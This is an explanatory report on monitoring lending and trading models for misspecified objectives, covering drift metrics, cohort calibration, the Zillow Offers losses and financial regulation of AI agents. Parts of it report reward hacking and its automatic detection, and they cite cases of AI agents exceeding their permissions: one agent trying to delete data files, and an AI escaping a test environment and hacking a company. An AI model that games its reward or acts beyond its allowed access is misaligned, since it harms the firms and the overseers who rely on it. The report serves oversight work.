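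The desk should monitor the agent's spread profit and inventory profit separately, rather than the share of total profit that comes from the spread. If the agent earns 3,000 from the spread and loses 1,000 on inventory, the spread accounts for 150% of its profit, so an alarm triggered by a share below 70% would miss the inventory loss.

### The population stability index

Lenders often monitor whether their applicants still resemble the people in the training data. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band at development, $e_i$, with the share among recent applicants, $a_i$:

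$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Suppose 50% of people were in the low-risk band at development, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The low-risk band contributes $-0.20\times\ln 0.6=0.10$ to the population stability index (PSI), the middle band contributes nothing and the high-risk band contributes $0.20\times\ln 2=0.14$, so the PSI is 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change.

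The PSI needs no repayment data, so the lender can calculate it as soon as applications arrive. It can reveal a new kind of applicant, or a fault in the data such as a missing income field that pushes everyone's score down. It can't show whether the change is good or bad. If the shares had moved the other way, from 30%, 30% and 40% to 50%, 30% and 20%, the PSI would also be 0.24, although the applicants would have become safer. It also doesn't respond to a change in how people with a given score behave, so it could be zero throughout the lending case above.

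The rule of thumb also does not adjust for the number of applicants. For small changes, the PSI is roughly the chi-squared statistic (a standard measure of the gap between observed and expected counts) divided by the number of recent applicants. With ten bands and 100 applicants a month, the PSI would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed, and it would exceed 0.1 in about a third of months. With 10,000 applicants a month, chance would produce a PSI of only about 0.001, so a real shift could stay below 0.1 and go unnoticed for a long time. A lender can avoid both problems by setting the threshold according to its own number of applicants.

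### Calibration by loan cohort

Calibration by cohort compares the predicted and actual default rates of loans made in the same period, with each group measured at the same age. The default rate of the whole portfolio can mislead because new loans have had little time to default. Suppose 1% of loans default in their first six months and 3% in the next six. A lender with 1,000 loans in each age group has 40 defaults on 2,000 loans, or 2%. If it triples its new lending, it has 60 defaults on 4,000 loans, and the rate falls to 1.5% although no loan has become safer.

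Suppose a model predicts a 4% default rate for three successive cohorts of 1,000 loans, and the actual rates are 4.1%, 4.0% and 6.2%. If the prediction were right, chance would usually keep the rate for a cohort of this size between about 2.8% and 5.2%, so the third cohort clearly stands out. The pooled rate of 4.8% would make the error look modest. Rajan, Seru and Vig exposed a growing error in the same way, by comparing predicted and actual mortgage defaults year by year.

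This method can detect a change in the relation between scores and defaults, which the PSI can't. Its results arrive only as loans mature, and it covers only approved applicants unless the lender also approves some people at random. Checking the calibration of default alone would also have missed the fall in margins, because the predicted and observed default rates were both 4%. The lender should therefore also compare predicted and realised margins for each cohort, which would have shown a predicted margin of 60 and a realised margin of 35.

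### Champion–challenger trials

In a champion–challenger trial, a firm compares the model in use, the champion, with one or more possible replacements. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) automates this for digital lenders, which make small, short-term loans to borrowers whose behaviour changes quickly. Every month, the system retrains its models on the latest data, tests them on loans made after the training period, and puts the best one into use. It can work with any algorithm, and the paper tests it with logistic regression, neural networks and two methods that combine many decision trees.

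On data from peer-to-peer, business and car loans, the tree-based models were consistently the best at identifying defaulters but needed frequent updates to remain so. Logistic regression and neural networks lost more of their performance over time. This evidence is more useful than most earlier research on credit scoring because the researchers tested the models on later loans. By their count, earlier studies usually tested models on loans from the same period as the training data.

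Amed and colleagues present the system as a way to prevent the erosion of value, but the performance measures they list are AUC, accuracy, the rate of bad loans and two other measures of how well a model separates defaulters from repayers. None of these includes the margin on a good loan. In the lending case above, such measures would provide no grounds for replacing the champion, and any replacement would be another model that predicts default.

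Monthly retraining also relies on old data. A common label is whether a borrower falls 90 days behind within 12 months of receiving the loan, so the newest loans with a complete label are already a year old, as Amed and colleagues point out. The model that scores best each month may also have done so by luck. With 1,000 test loans, 40 defaults and a true AUC of 0.75, the measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.045. Testing all the models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, but a lead of 0.01 would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

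A live trial gives stronger evidence. The lender randomly assigns new applicants to the champion or the challenger, lets each model decide, and compares the profit per applicant. The comparison captures anything that affects profit, including early repayment, but it takes many loans. In the original lending case, the profit on a loan is either 60 or −900, with a standard deviation of about 188. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 per loan, the lender would need about 5,500 loans under each model, or just under 1,000 for a difference of 24.

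A trial comparing two models shows which one is better, not whether either is profitable. If both models predict default and both attract borrowers who repay early, the lender will lose money with either one, and the trial will show no difference between them.

### Control groups

A control group can help a firm tell a failing model from a worsening market. A lender, for example, can randomly set aside 5% of applicants and decide their cases with a fixed older rule. Suppose profit per loan falls from 21.6 to −2.4 under the model and from 18 to −6 in the control group. Both have dropped by 24, so the cause is probably outside the model, which still does better than the old rule by 3.6 per loan. If the control group had stayed at 18, the lender would have reason to suspect the model. The control group can't show whether both rules share the wrong objective, so the lender still has to compare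 their profits with its written goal.

A controlled comparison is harder for a trading firm because its agents share a market. If a new agent's orders move prices, they also change the results of the simple quoting rule that serves as the control. The firm can reduce the problem by running the two on different days or on unrelated securities, but it then needs more data to average out the differences between those days or securities.

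### Late outcomes and false alarms

Waiting for the final outcome is expensive. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month will make 12,000 before the first has a complete twelve-month label. If each earns 24 less than before, profit falls by 288,000. Early indicators shorten the wait, but they may be poor predictors of the final result. Repayment of the first loan was a poor predictor at the UK lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied. Before relying on an indicator, the lender should therefore use completed loans to check how well it predicted profit.

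Adding indicators brings more false alarms. If a firm tracks 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, the firm has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that month and can expect about 12 in a year. Staff who investigate a dozen false alarms a year may stop taking alarms seriously.

The firm could lower the false alarm rate for each measure to 0.25%, which cuts the monthly chance of any false alarm to about 5%. But this makes real problems harder to detect. For a cohort of 1,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 4%, the alarm would sound at an observed rate of about 5.9% instead of 5.2%. A better compromise is to choose one or two outcome measures in advance, give them sensitive thresholds, and use the other measures mainly to find the cause after an alarm. The firm can also wait for a second bad month before acting on an early indicator, though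 this delays its response by a month.

### When an early indicator becomes a target

An early indicator is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Suppose the lender tells its product team to reduce early repayment. The team favours applicants who are unlikely to get a cheaper loan elsewhere. Early repayment falls and the margin on good loans returns to 60, but these applicants default 8% of the time. The profit per loan is now $0.92\times60-0.08\times900=-16.8$, down from the −2.4 that prompted the change. The examiners' bonuses at the UK lender had a similar flaw.

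An indicator can become a target even if nobody's pay depends on it. If a system like PDx promoted whichever model had the best early indicator each month, it would be optimising that indicator through selection. With four candidates a month, it would have 48 chances a year to find a model that scores well on the indicator for reasons that don't raise profit. The firm should therefore keep at least one outcome measure out of training, model selection and pay. It should also re-estimate the link between each early indicator and final profit whenever a cohort matures. In the example, the lender would find that cohorts with little early repayment, which used to be profitable, now lose money.

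### Automatic detection of reward hacking

Researchers have tried to automate the comparison of proxy and outcome for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors and tests them in 15 environments, mostly video games, simulated robots and grid worlds. One detector calculates the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over 50 time steps and raises an alarm if it falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Another compares the ratio of the two rewards with its normal value. A third detects unusual sequences of actions and doesn't need a measure of the true reward.

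Three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes (single runs of a task). Judged against these labels, 78.4% of the combined detectors' alarms were correct (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking (recall). These rates are encouraging for an automatic check, but Shihab and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the same labelled episodes, with cross-validation to limit the resulting bias. None of the environments was financial.

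Precision would probably be lower in a firm where reward hacking is rare. If 20% of the labelled episodes involved hacking, the reported rates would imply false alarms in about 5.6% of normal episodes. If the same detectors monitored 1,000 trading sessions of which 10 involved hacking, they would catch about 8 and raise about 56 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be correct.

The correlation check also depends on how quickly the true result arrives. A market maker that records its spread income every minute has 50 observations in less than an hour. A lender with one completed cohort a month would need more than four years to collect as many. It would do better to compare risk and profit across the loans within each cohort, as in the example of safer and riskier borrowers.

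### Why did Zillow stop buying houses?

Zillow, an American property website, had a written objective and a numerical limit, but it still lost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them. When it announced the programme's closure on an investor call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to be a market maker that took little risk on house prices. It had meant to keep its average profit or loss per home within 2 percentage points of break-even, which required accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead.

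Zillow blamed its forecasts for the losses. Its average result went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. It forecast up to $265 million in further losses, mainly on homes it had yet to take over. Home prices were still rising, but much more slowly than before, according to the finance chief, Allen Parker.

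Zillow's published accuracy figures would have been a poor guide to this risk. Its *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports that the Zestimate, its home valuation model, had a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. These figures concern a home's current value, but Zillow Offers also had to predict how that value would change before resale. Even errors that average zero can lose money when owners choose which offers to accept. If Zillow values two $300,000 homes at $315,000 and $285,000 and offers those amounts, the first owner is more likely to sell, and Zillow would then overpay by $15,000. About 90% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer did not sell to Zillow, so this selection effect could have been substantial, although the filings don't measure it.

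Zillow also appears to have wanted to buy homes in volume. Parker said on the call that the company had decided to buy faster after its first-quarter performance, at a time when its forecasts were lagging behind rising prices. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold, the same average overpayment would have cost about $95 million.

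Investors who sued Zillow made a more serious claim, described in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington that allowed most of the case to proceed. Zillow aimed to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month by 2024. When it missed its purchase targets, it allegedly started "Project Ketchup", which raised offers by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points above the prices set by its algorithm and analysts. A 2024 order, which Zillow (2026) included in a filing to the U.S. Supreme Court, adds that purchases more than doubled in one quarter after the increases began.

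No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The court had to assume they were for its 2022 ruling, and an appeals court decided in 2025 only that the investors could sue as a group. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027. Even if Zillow raised its offers, it may have had more than one motive. An algorithm that lagged 5% behind a rising market would have needed a 5% correction to make competitive offers, and the same increase would also have helped managers meet a volume target.

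The filings support both explanations, but not equally. Zillow's statements establish the forecast error and the decision to buy faster. The claim that managers overrode the model's prices to reach a volume target remains unproven, and no filing shows how much each cause contributed to the losses. If the claim is true, the misspecified objective was the managers' purchase target, not the pricing model's training objective.

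The earliest warning was Zillow's second-quarter gain of 5.76%, almost three times the limit. The 2022 ruling quotes Zillow's chief operating officer attributing "a good chunk" of that gain to rising house prices. Zillow was therefore earning money from a market move it had not forecast, much like the market maker whose profit shifts from the spread to its inventory. An alert for unexpected gains as well as losses would have flagged the problem before the third quarter's purchases.

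Profit on completed sales would have revealed the problem too late. Zillow's homes division reported a gross loss of about $237 million in the third quarter, but without the write-down it would have made a gross profit of about $67 million. The homes sold that quarter were still making money, while losses were building up in the unsold homes. Two quicker indicators were the ratio of homes bought to homes sold, which was more than three to one, and the gap between what Zillow had paid and the latest estimate of the resale price. That estimate was uncertain, and in February 2022 Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster, and on better terms, than it had projected.

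## Who must act when a model departs from its goal, and what do supervisors expect?

An alarm protects a firm only if someone has the authority to act on it and no strong reason to ignore it. Zillow's results for the second quarter of 2021 showed a gain far outside the limit the company had set itself, and in the next quarter it bought 9,680 homes. Supervisors largely let firms decide how to divide responsibility, and much of what they have published on AI objectives is guidance rather than law. The lenders and trading desks used as examples here are made up.

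### Who owns the objective?

The head of the business line that uses a model should be responsible for its objective, because that person is accountable for the profit and knows what the model is for. Risk and compliance staff should set the limits on losses and conduct, because the business head gains from looser limits. Developers turn the objective and limits into a label or a reward. They can propose changes but shouldn't approve their own.

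| Decision | Who makes it | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | Business head | Senior management |
| Set limits on risk and conduct | Risk and compliance | Senior management |
| Change a label, reward or cutoff | Business head, on the developers' proposal | Independent reviewer |
| Stop the model | Risk control or staff on duty | Nobody |
| Restart the model | Business head | Risk control and independent reviewer |

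Someone who answers for the business result needs to approve changes to a model's target, even those that look like technical details. Suppose a developer starts counting loans as bad at 90 days behind instead of 60, and the model's AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.78. The two figures aren't comparable because the model now predicts a different event. Borrowers who fall 75 days behind and then catch up now count as good, even if chasing their payments costs the lender more than it earns from them. Similarly, a developer who lowers a trading agent's inventory penalty because simulated profit improves also raises the risk the desk takes.

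The US banking agencies' guidance of April 2026 describes the reviewer's job as "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve, reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. If a reviewer without that standing correctly reports that a twelve-month label ignores most of a five-year loan, the lender may deploy the model anyway. The agencies also warn about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. However, they write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the organisation is structured, so a small lender could use an outside expert instead of creating a department.

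The reviewer can start with the perfect-optimiser test, which requires no new data, and should question unexpected profits as well as unexpected losses.

Bought models are harder to challenge because a vendor may keep its code and methods secret, so the lender may not know what loss function the vendor used. The agencies still expect the bank to understand and validate the product. A provider may also change the underlying model without adequate notice, according to the June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. A lender can require notice in its contract, then test each new version on its own completed loans and compare the profits.

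### Which response fits which breach?

When a model's results stay outside the bank's thresholds, the agencies suggest that the bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. They don't specify which response fits which breach. A firm should decide that in advance, because the people who earn money from a model are likely to find reasons to wait after a breach.

| Response | When it fits | Lender | Market maker |
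|---|---|---|---|
| Review | An indicator moves, but no limit is broken | Early repayments rise for a month | Inventory supplies most of a week's profit |
| Tighter limits | The cause is unknown and exposure is growing | Approve fewer loans of the affected type | Halve the position cap |
| Rollback | The problem began with a recent change | Restore the previous scorecard | Restore the previous policy |
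| Shutdown | The conduct may be illegal, or the possible loss is more than the firm can bear | Staff decide all applications | Block new orders and cancel waiting ones |

For an ordinary loss of money, a simple calculation can help to set the threshold for stopping. Let $q$ be the probability that the model is faulty, $g$ the daily profit if it is sound and $l$ the daily loss if it is faulty. Running the model while staff investigate earns an average of $(1-q)g-ql$ a day, so the firm should stop it when

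$$q>\frac{g}{g+l}.$$

A firm can calculate when to stop an agent in the same way that a lender calculates its break-even default rate. If a sound agent earns 10,000 a day and a faulty one loses 20,000, the firm should stop the agent once the probability of a fault exceeds one in three. If a faulty agent could lose 990,000 a day, the threshold falls to 1%. The calculation assumes that the firm cares only about the average result, so a firm that could not survive the loss should stop at a lower probability. A firm that intends to obey the law shouldn't weigh profit against a suspected violation in this way.

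Rolling back a model to an earlier version fixes a bad update, but it can't fix an objective that both versions share. An older default model, like the current one, doesn't account for falling margins. Rollback also affects only new decisions, since the lender still holds the loans the newer model approved. According to the FSB's draft, some AI systems can also be difficult or impossible to restore to an earlier version.

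A firm that shuts down a trading agent still carries the risk of the agent's positions. A market maker that stops quoting still owns its inventory. A bank that switches off a hedging agent still owes the payoff on the option it sold, and its existing hedge becomes less accurate as the share price moves. The shutdown plan therefore has to name a replacement, such as a standard delta hedge or a trader with instructions to reduce the position gradually.

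Under the division of duties above, one person can stop the model, but restarting it takes several people. An unnecessary stop usually costs a few hours or days of profit, whereas a premature restart can repeat the original loss. The people who want to restart the model may also have bonuses that depend on its profit.

### Why should limits sit outside the model?

A large enough profit can outweigh a penalty in an agent's reward, and a language model may not follow a written limit. A separate program that checks every order does not depend on the agent's reward or on how the agent interprets the rule.

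Suppose a desk caps a position at 100 shares. The agent holds 60, has waiting orders to buy 30 more, and now tries to buy another 20. If all the orders execute, the agent will hold 110 shares, so the program that checks its orders should count the waiting ones and reject the new one. If the program counted only current holdings, it would calculate a position of 80 and accept the order. The program also needs its own record of positions, because the agent's may be wrong.

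The program also needs independent prices. If a position's value is limited to 1 million, an agent can hold 10,000 shares at a market price of 100. If the program used the agent's estimate of 80 instead, the agent could hold 12,500. An agent whose reward rises with the size of its position could therefore benefit from undervaluing its shares.

A stop control should remove the agent's access to the market rather than ask the agent to stop trading, and the agent should not be able to edit the program that enforces it. Two cases illustrate the risk of an agent exceeding its limits. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study of a large life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight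 of agentic AI* reports that in July 2026, AI built by OpenAI escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the company Hugging Face.

External limits only restrict what the designer thought to measure. A position cap, for example, may do little to stop a spoofing agent, because such an agent may hold almost no position. Ten agents capped at 100 shares each could together hold 1,000, which may be more than the firm intended, so the desk also needs a combined limit. It should also count rejected orders, because an agent that repeatedly hits its cap may have found a bet that its designers did not expect.

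Approval thresholds have a similar gap. Reuters (2026) reports that the FSB's draft suggested requiring human approval for high-risk actions such as financial transactions above a threshold. If the threshold is 10,000 per payment, an agent could make 20 payments of 9,000 without approval. A daily limit on total payments would catch this.

### Binding rules

Several binding rules affect a model's objective or limits, although none prescribes a reward function. The market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers that connect directly to an exchange to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Both the US and EU rules apply whether the orders come from a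 fixed formula or an agent trained on profit.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Credit scoring is still allowed, but it is subject to duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading or loans to companies.

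A lender could meet those duties with a model that predicts either default or lifetime profit. The Act requires the lender to document the system, which may help a supervisor discover which target the lender chose, but it doesn't require the lender to choose the target that is best for borrowers.

The UK's Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied since July 2023, comes closer to regulating the goal itself. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must monitor those outcomes, check whether some groups of customers fare worse than others and deal with the problems they find. A lender can't defend a model that favours borrowers likely to pay late fees just by showing that it earns the intended profit. The high-cost loans that Dobbie and colleagues studied were made years before the duty existed.

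The SEC proposed a more direct rule for brokers and investment advisers in July 2023. A firm would have had to eliminate a conflict of interest, or neutralise its effect, if its use of predictive analytics with investors put its own interests ahead of theirs. For example, suppose a trading app sends customers the alerts that lead to the most trades. That target serves the broker's interest in commissions, but customers may lose money by trading too often. The broker would have had to examine the alerts for this conflict. Critics objected that the rule could cover tools as simple as spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Brokers must still act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend investments, but an alert may not count as a recommendation.

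The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warns in its annual oversight report that "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions" could lead AI agents to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets (FINRA, 2025). It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to involve people and how to restrict what agents do. The report creates no new legal requirements, but FINRA's existing Rule 3110 requires brokers to maintain a reasonably designed system of supervision, whatever technology they use. A broker that ignored the warning could therefore break that rule if its supervision was inadequate.

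### SR 26-2 and its gap

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the guidance known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the main American text on model risk since 2011. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually complex or widespread models.

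The agencies write that a sound model whose outputs are accurate and consistent with its design objective can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. This describes objective misspecification fairly well, though the passage doesn't use the term. An example would be a lender using an accurate default model as if it measured profit.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards. According to the FDIC's notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), failing to follow the guidance will not "alone" lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act if poorly managed model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who objects to a bank's label would therefore have to point to the danger it creates, not just to a departure from the guidance.

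A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies ask banks to rely on their general risk management for these systems. The detailed guidance therefore covers a conventional credit scorecard but not a language model that approves loans. The footnote also doesn't define agentic AI, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers a hedging agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent chooses its own trades, but it is also a kind of quantitative model that banks have studied for years.

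The agencies also plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. The request would collect views from banks and the public but impose no duties, so it would not close the gap by itself.

### What international bodies and central banks have said

The FSB published the final version of its 12 voluntary sound practices on 15 October 2026. Four cover governance across the firm, and eight cover managing AI from selection to monitoring. The FSB had already warned in 2024 that AI systems not calibrated to stay within legal and ethical boundaries could harm financial stability, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*.

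The June draft was more specific. It listed goal misalignment and reward hacking among the reasons agents might make wrong decisions, and noted that these errors might appear only after deployment. It defined reward hacking as finding a shortcut or loophole that raises the score without achieving the intended goal. This is slightly broader than the earlier definition for trading agents, because the shortcut doesn't have to make the result worse.

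The draft also warned that agents can set or change their own objectives as they learn from their surroundings. This complicates ownership, since the business head may have approved a goal that the agent no longer pursues. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report adds that agents' actions can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A firm should therefore review a new tool or prompt as a change to the model, just as it would a new reward.

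The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. CNA reports that the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The change matters for how a firm writes objectives. If a firm tells an agent to increase sales, it can't rely on the agent to assume that fraud is forbidden, as a new employee usually would.

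Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change*, a speech published on 30 June, that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify market volatility, especially if their objectives "drift from original goals or public policy objectives" (Breeden, 2026). An agent that drifts from its original goal has failed its firm, but one that conflicts with public policy may not have. For example, an agent that sells during a crash may be doing exactly what its firm wants while making the crash worse.

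Breeden raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into agents' objective functions. A firm would have little reason to do this alone. If selling early in a crash saves the firm 5 million, a penalty that makes its agent wait costs it that amount, while others get most of the benefit of a calmer market. She also suggested a kill switch or circuit breaker that could limit trading across the market. This would not depend on each firm's willingness to give up profit.

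Breeden also doubted that technology-neutral rules would remain sufficient, and thought it unlikely that a person could approve every action an agent takes. Trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, Breeden said. The speech creates no obligations. The Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank are still experimenting with simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

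### Flexible principles or specific duties?

The financial industry generally prefers principles to prescriptive rules. In its response to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), an industry group, asked for principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral guidance. It also argued that regulators should not turn the draft's examples of good practice into prescriptive requirements, and welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI carries risks too (GFMA, 2026).

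There are good reasons for this view beyond the industry's interest in lighter rules. A consumer lender and a market maker need different objectives, and a supervisor knows less than either about how its business earns money. A required metric could also become a target. If supervisors demanded an AUC of at least 0.75, lenders would have a new reason to choose models by AUC, even when another model would lead to better loans. Specific rules can also become outdated. Had the FSB's idea of "synthetic employees" been binding, firms might have reorganised their controls around it before the FSB abandoned it four months later.

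The case for specific duties is that a firm can satisfy a vague principle on paper. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the same consultation, supported the FSB's 12 practices but proposed additions that would turn an aspiration into "an examinable control". One was tested deactivation, which would require a firm to show that it can switch an agent off. An examiner can watch a desk cancel its orders and measure how long it takes, but would find it much harder to assess whether human oversight is "appropriate".

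Specific duties are also more useful where the harm falls on people outside the firm. A firm has good reason to fix a model that loses it money, but much less reason to fix one that profits by misleading other traders or overcharging borrowers. Guidance on aligning a model with the firm's strategy does not help when the model profits from such harm, because it may already be aligned with that strategy.

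Guidance can influence what examiners ask even when it is not binding. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a law firm's summary of the June draft, expects the non-binding practices to affect supervision. It advises firms to divide accountability among their business, technology, legal, compliance, risk and audit functions.

Supervisors could sensibly require specific controls that work in much the same way at every firm, such as external order limits, tested stop controls, and records of who approved each change to a reward or label. Firms would still choose their own objectives, within rules that protect customers and markets. Examiners would have something definite to check without having to design each firm's reward function. These controls would not catch every misspecified objective, however. The lender whose margins fell while its default rate stayed at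 4% could pass a test of its stop controls and still lose money on every new cohort.
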